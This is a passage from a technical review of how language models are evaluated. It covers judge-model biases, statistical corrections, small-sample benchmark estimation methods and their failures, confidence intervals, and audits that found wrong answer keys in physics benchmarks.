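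This complicates the remedy Hua and colleagues propose but doesn't refute it. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the model's answer matched it, and two different judges gave nearly identical results on ARC-Challenge. AlpacaEval's judge has no answer key and must choose the better of two responses, so its instructions can affect the result much more.

### Bridge: comparing judges with people

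A judge could be perfectly consistent across prompts and still disagree with people. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, including Sun, model that disagreement with a method called Bridge. They assume that each response has a hidden score for how much people like it, and that people's ratings depend on where this score falls between a series of cut-offs. The judge has a hidden score too:

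judge's score = β × human score + γ·X

X is a list of features of the response, such as its length or use of bold text. Each entry of γ measures how much more the judge favours one of these features than people do, and is negative if the judge favours it less. β adjusts for scale.

Both scores are hidden, so the team uses a "logit trick" to recover the judge's score from the probability it assigns to each rating. Software can read these probabilities directly for some models. For others, the team sampled the judge's answer 50 times and counted how often each rating appeared. In the pass/fail case, the judge's hidden score is the logit of its probability of a pass, log(p / (1 − p)). With more than two ratings, the software searches for the scores and cut-offs that best reproduce the probabilities. It then fits an ordered logistic regression that predicts human ratings from the judge's scores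 and the features.

Suppose a judge gives a response an 88% chance of passing, which is a logit of 2. If β is 2 and the human cut-off is 0, the human score is 2 / 2 = 1 and the chance that a person would pass the response is 73%, so the judge was overconfident. If the response is also one standard deviation longer than average and γ for length is −0.5, the human score becomes (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25 and the chance rises to 78%, because the judge gave less credit for length than people do.

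The team tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, on about 2,780 BigGen Bench responses that people had rated on a five-point scale and 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions for which users had compared two responses. They fitted Bridge with 20 to 320 human ratings and no features. On average over the judges, its corrected ratings were more accurate than the raw ones on both datasets, and its probabilities matched human choices better. Bridge also did at least as well as an ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and clearly better on BigGen Bench. The team also tried showing human-rated examples to GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but this helped only slightly.

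With the features added, the team could look for particular disagreements:

| Feature | γ on Chatbot Arena, range over six judges | Who favours it more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −2.05 to −0.54 | People |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 to −0.32 | People |
| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | Judges |

The result for length is surprising, because AlpacaEval's developers added a correction to stop judges from rewarding long answers. Both findings could be true if judges like length but people like it even more. A penalty for length would then move the judge further from human opinion, although people's taste for long answers isn't necessarily a good standard. The ranges also don't show which judge is most biased, since a judge that gives more extreme probabilities tends to have larger coefficients throughout.

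Finding such differences takes far more human data than correcting the ratings does. With half of the data, the method detected only 60% of the differences it found with the full data on BigGen Bench, and 46% on Chatbot Arena. The coefficients are also associations, so they don't prove that adding bold text would change a judge's score. The main risk is that the formula is wrong. In a simulation where the judge's score had a curved relationship with the features, a moderate curve barely affected the estimates of γ but raised the average error in the predicted human probabilities from 0.2 to 7.7 points.

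### Judges as noisy instruments

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. They treat the judge's verdicts as noisy labels and use a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers and wrongly flags good ones.

Suppose the limit is 25% bad answers, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of answers. The test subtracts a margin for uncertainty from that 30%. With 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model, the margin is about 5 points, so a model passes if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its answers. Almost all of that margin comes from having only 100 human labels, so a million more judge labels would barely reduce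 it.

Using a poor judge can be worse than testing with human labels alone. Under the condition that Feng and colleagues derive, if the model's true failure rate were 20%, the judge described above would improve on a test with only human labels, but a judge that flagged 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones would not. In their experiments, prediction-powered inference, a more general way to combine a few human labels with many machine ones, usually detected safe models more often than their method did. They accept that loss because their method shows what is wrong with a judge and helps in choosing a better one. On a dataset of toxic comments, pooling several judge prompts caught more bad answers and raised fewer false alarms than either of the single prompts they tried.

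The method suits common failures better than rare ones. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 human labels will contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate how many failures the judge catches. Bridge would be more useful for correcting the ratings of individual responses or explaining why a judge and people disagree, but it doesn't provide a pass/fail test with a controlled risk of approving a bad model.

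## When do the small-sample estimates fail?

Maia Polo and colleagues got errors of about 2 points on target models that were mostly similar to the source models. Other researchers have since gotten worse results when they tried the methods on less similar models and on harder comparisons.

### Stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Each target model was tested on only 50 items.

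The first test was easy, with a random 75% of the models used as source models and the rest as targets. On average, gp-IRT, which combines the anchor score with IRT predictions, had an error 29.9% lower than the plain average of a random sample. Doubling the number of random items would reduce the error by about as much.

A much simpler method did better. It draws 50 random items and fits a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small, to predict the full-benchmark score from the answers. This cut the error by 37.2%, which suggests that choosing the items carefully matters less than learning how the answers relate to the full score. Ridge regression with 50 items had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for random sampling with 100. These averages don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that random sampling beats every method if it gets twice as many items.

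In their harder test, they extrapolated from the weakest half of the models (the source models) to the strongest 30% (the targets). The table shows average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-sample average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
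| p-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

With 50 items, ridge regression was 203.3% worse than random sampling, averaged over the benchmarks. This is probably because it learned only from weak models, and its small weights pull every estimate towards their scores. gp-IRT was only 5.1% worse, but using the source models' results still didn't improve on random sampling. With 200 items, gp-IRT was 16.5% worse than random sampling, probably because extra items don't remove the bias in p-IRT. None of the earlier methods consistently beat the random-sample average.

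The exception was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), an established statistical technique that Zhang and colleagues adapted to benchmarks. The target model runs a random set of items. The tester then fits a regression that predicts the model's result on each item from the source models' results on the same item, and calculates:

AIPW estimate = score on the items run + share of items not run × (average prediction for items not run − average prediction for items run)

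Suppose a model is tested on 50 of a benchmark's 14,000 items and gets 60% right. The predictions average 60% for those items and 64% for the rest. The sample was harder than the full benchmark, so the estimate rises to about 64%. If every prediction were 10 points too high, the averages would be 70% and 74%, and the estimate would be the same. If the predictions were useless, the two averages would usually be close, and the estimate would stay near the plain score of 60%.

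AIPW cut the error by 30.4% for similar models and 12.6% for stronger ones. In the harder test, it beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The gain depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the actual results. If the sample is a small part of the benchmark, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the typical error by up to 29%, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only about 13%.

Besides strength, Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity between a target model and the source models, meaning how often they succeed and fail on the same items beyond what their scores would produce by chance. Two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Errors tended to be larger for less similar models with almost every method, including AIPW, but not with random sampling.

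These findings don't contradict the good results that Maia Polo and colleagues got when they split models by date. Their target models were newer but not necessarily stronger, and many new models on public leaderboards are variants of existing ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models by score and left out the 20% between the source and target groups, so every target was clearly stronger than every source model. Developers testing a new model often have results from its predecessor, which makes their task easier than this test. Even in this harder test, gp-IRT lost its advantage over random sampling but wasn't wildly wrong. With 100 items, its average error was 3.4 points, compared with 3.1 for random sampling.

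### Models with similar scores

Many testers care more about which of two models is better than about either model's exact score. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest gap between two models' scores on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

If two models with scores near 70% are each tested on a separate random sample of 100 items, their true scores must differ by about 5.5 points for an 80% chance of ranking them correctly. A smaller difference is enough if both are tested on the same items, because an error that is the same for both doesn't affect their order. A method can therefore have large estimation errors and still rank models well.

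With 10 items from MMLU, two models had to differ by at least 12.5 points to be ranked reliably when the tinyBenchmarks method chose the items, and by 20 points when the items were random. Anchor Points, which clusters items using the source models' confidence in their answers, was the best method at this size. Even so, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor) or 6 on BIG-bench Hard.

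Models of the same size often have similar scores, which makes ranking them harder. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were at most that far apart. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs too close to rank reliably.

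With about 250 items, every method in the wider comparison could reliably rank models 2 points apart, but random sampling had by then become about as good as the others. A tester who needs to separate close models therefore gains little from choosing items carefully.

Yauney and colleagues mainly tested tinyBenchmarks' item selection, without the IRT predictions that p-IRT and gp-IRT add. They say versions with predictions gave similar results in early experiments, but their main figures don't test gp-IRT directly. They also accept that 10 well-chosen items can give a general sense of a model's performance. The top model in a group is often far enough ahead of most others for a small set to identify it, even when the ranking of the middle models is unreliable.

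### Errors of up to 17 points

Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker AMD got much larger errors in *MINCE* when they tried the released 100-item MMLU set on seven models, most of them newer than the original source models. The errors ranged from 0.1 to 17 points and averaged 5.3. They ran the set through lm-evaluation-harness, which returns the gp-IRT estimate, so the errors don't come from mistakenly using a raw average of the answers. One model accounts for much of the average error, but the other six still average about 3.3 points, only slightly better than the 3.7 points expected from 100 random items for a model that scores 70%.

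Their own method, MINCE, had an average error of 0.44 points on the same models, but it used 1,500 MMLU items. Using fifteen times as many items would alone cut the error of random sampling by almost three-quarters. MINCE is random sampling with a rule for choosing the sample size. It simulates thousands of random subsets using results from a few models, and stops when another 500 items would reduce a near-worst-case error by less than one point. The 0.44 figure comes from a single draw of items, and the average error over 100 draws was 0.85 points.

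The comparison therefore shows that gp-IRT can be badly wrong for an individual model, not that MINCE makes better use of each item. Outdated item parameters might cause such errors, but so might a difference in how the testers ran the models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined MMLU results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM and found that estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two testing procedures.

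They also warn that item parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of language models can be much less precise than those estimated from large human samples. Testing the same model again doesn't solve this, because it adds no new test-taker. gp-IRT treats the estimated parameters as exact and gives a single number, so a tester would get no warning of a 17-point error.

### Intervals with a guarantee

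Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) try to provide that warning in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, produces a 95% confidence interval that is valid even if the statistical model of how language models answer is wrong.

It starts with a logistic formula much like the one in *tinyBenchmarks*, fitted to earlier models' results. The software then picks questions for the new model one at a time. It favours questions with uncertain outcomes and, early on, those that would teach it most about the model's abilities, but every question keeps some chance of selection. After each answer it updates the abilities and calculates:

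one round's estimate = average predicted chance over all questions + (actual result − predicted chance) / (number of questions × chance of picking this question)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the software's predicted chances of success average 70%. It picks a question that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection, twice the chance under uniform sampling. The software predicted a 60% chance that the model would answer this question correctly, but the model gets it wrong. This round's estimate is 0.70 − 0.60 / 2, or 40%. Estimates from single rounds vary a lot, but the final estimate averages all of them.

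Dividing by the chance of selection makes up for uneven picking, since a question twice as likely to come up counts half as much each time. Over repeated draws, the corrections average out to the predictions' mean error on the whole benchmark, however bad the predictions are. Poor predictions make the rounds vary more and so widen the interval, but it should still contain the true score about 95% of the time, which is the main advantage over p-IRT.

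The guarantee is approximate and improves with more questions. Wu and colleagues also calculated a simple interval with an exact guarantee, but with 1,200 questions it extended 157 points on either side of the estimate.

They tested the method on about 4,400 leaderboard models, using the older half as history and the newer half as targets. On MMLU-Pro, the method's interval from 1,500 questions was as narrow as one from about 7,500 random questions. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than a percentage point with the fewest questions. It didn't vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

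The method needs far more questions than *tinyBenchmarks*. Wu and colleagues ran between 2.5% and 25% of each question bank, or 300 to 3,000 questions for MMLU-Pro. Tuning the method takes further queries on other models, and the questions are harder to run in parallel because the method asks them one at a time. Most of the gain depends on past results. When the team kept only 0.1% of them, the advantage was small, and with no useful past information the method can't be expected to beat random sampling.

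### Renewed benchmarks and larger models

Sun and Maia Polo have since worked on two projects that partly address these problems. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Polo and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark regularly updated with new questions about figures and tables in recent scientific papers, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. The team ran the first version, which had 16,328 questions from 250 papers, on 17 models that can read images.

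The team re-runs only a few old models on each new version of the benchmark, instead of all of them as would normally be necessary, to estimate how difficult the new questions are. They use the Rasch model, and the models that aren't re-run keep their ability estimates from earlier versions. To choose which models to re-run, the team takes old questions that range from easy to hard and, for each one, finds a model with close to a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

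The team tested the method on four successive versions of the benchmark and found that re-running three to five of the 19 models was generally enough to predict the overall scores of the rest. Predictions were worse for single scientific fields and for a version with fewer questions. The method also worked when the questions changed greatly, on a set built from papers more than ten years old.

LiveXiv deals with ageing questions but helps little with extrapolation, because every new model still has to run the full current version. It reduces the amount of evaluation only for old models.

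Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, address extrapolation more directly by modelling how abilities grow as developers build larger models. The method assumes that a few hidden skills determine the scores on many benchmarks, and that each skill depends on the model's size and the amount of training text:

skill = family's efficiency + a × log(size) + b × log(training text) + c × log(size) × log(training text)

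A family is a group of related models, such as Llama 3. Each skill has its own values of a, b and c, which are the same for all families, so one small model can be enough to estimate a new family's efficiency. An S-shaped curve then turns a weighted sum of the skills into a benchmark score.

The team collected data on 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. For each family in turn, they held out every model except the smallest and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's errors were often lower than those of earlier scaling laws. The team labelled the skills in the three-skill version reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge on both size and training text.

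Sloth can forecast a larger model's performance before that model is trained, which no method based on the model's own answers can do. But it usually needs results from at least one model in the family, as well as the size and training data, which developers of closed models seldom publish. Polo and colleagues also say that the most accurate version is not guaranteed to work on models very different from those it was fitted to. Such a forecast could be a starting point for the method of Wu and colleagues, who suggest adding information about model families. A bad forecast would then widen the interval without making it invalid.

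### Precise estimates of a flawed benchmark

A shortened benchmark can preserve the average score and still miss something else the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) shrank two social-bias benchmarks and, at some sizes, compared five selections of items. For one model on the image-based benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy across selections rose from 0.8 points with half the items to 2.9 with about an eighth. The standard deviation of its bias score rose from 0.2 to 0.7, which is large compared with the model's full-benchmark bias score of 3.2.

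The full benchmark can also be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the questions, answer keys and grading of six physics benchmarks. In the three built from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of the 152 apparent model errors they reviewed to the benchmark or its grader. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same value.

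OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 47.3% over four attempts on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. After corrections, its average rose to 78.7%, but the number of questions also fell from 202 to 116, and the audit had concentrated on questions that the model had failed. The original score was equivalent to about 96 correct answers, which would be 83% of 116, so dropping questions could explain the whole increase. The evidence from CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is stronger. Ansari and colleagues kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader throughout, and the model's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

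A short test that perfectly predicted the original CMT-Benchmark score would have given 61.0%. IRT doesn't correct for wrong answer keys, because a question with a wrong key can look like a very hard question that even strong models fail. Experts could check 100 anchor items much faster than a whole benchmark, but correcting only those answers would make the estimate unreliable, because the item parameters come from results graded with the old key. Testers would first have to repair the rest of the benchmark and regrade the source models.
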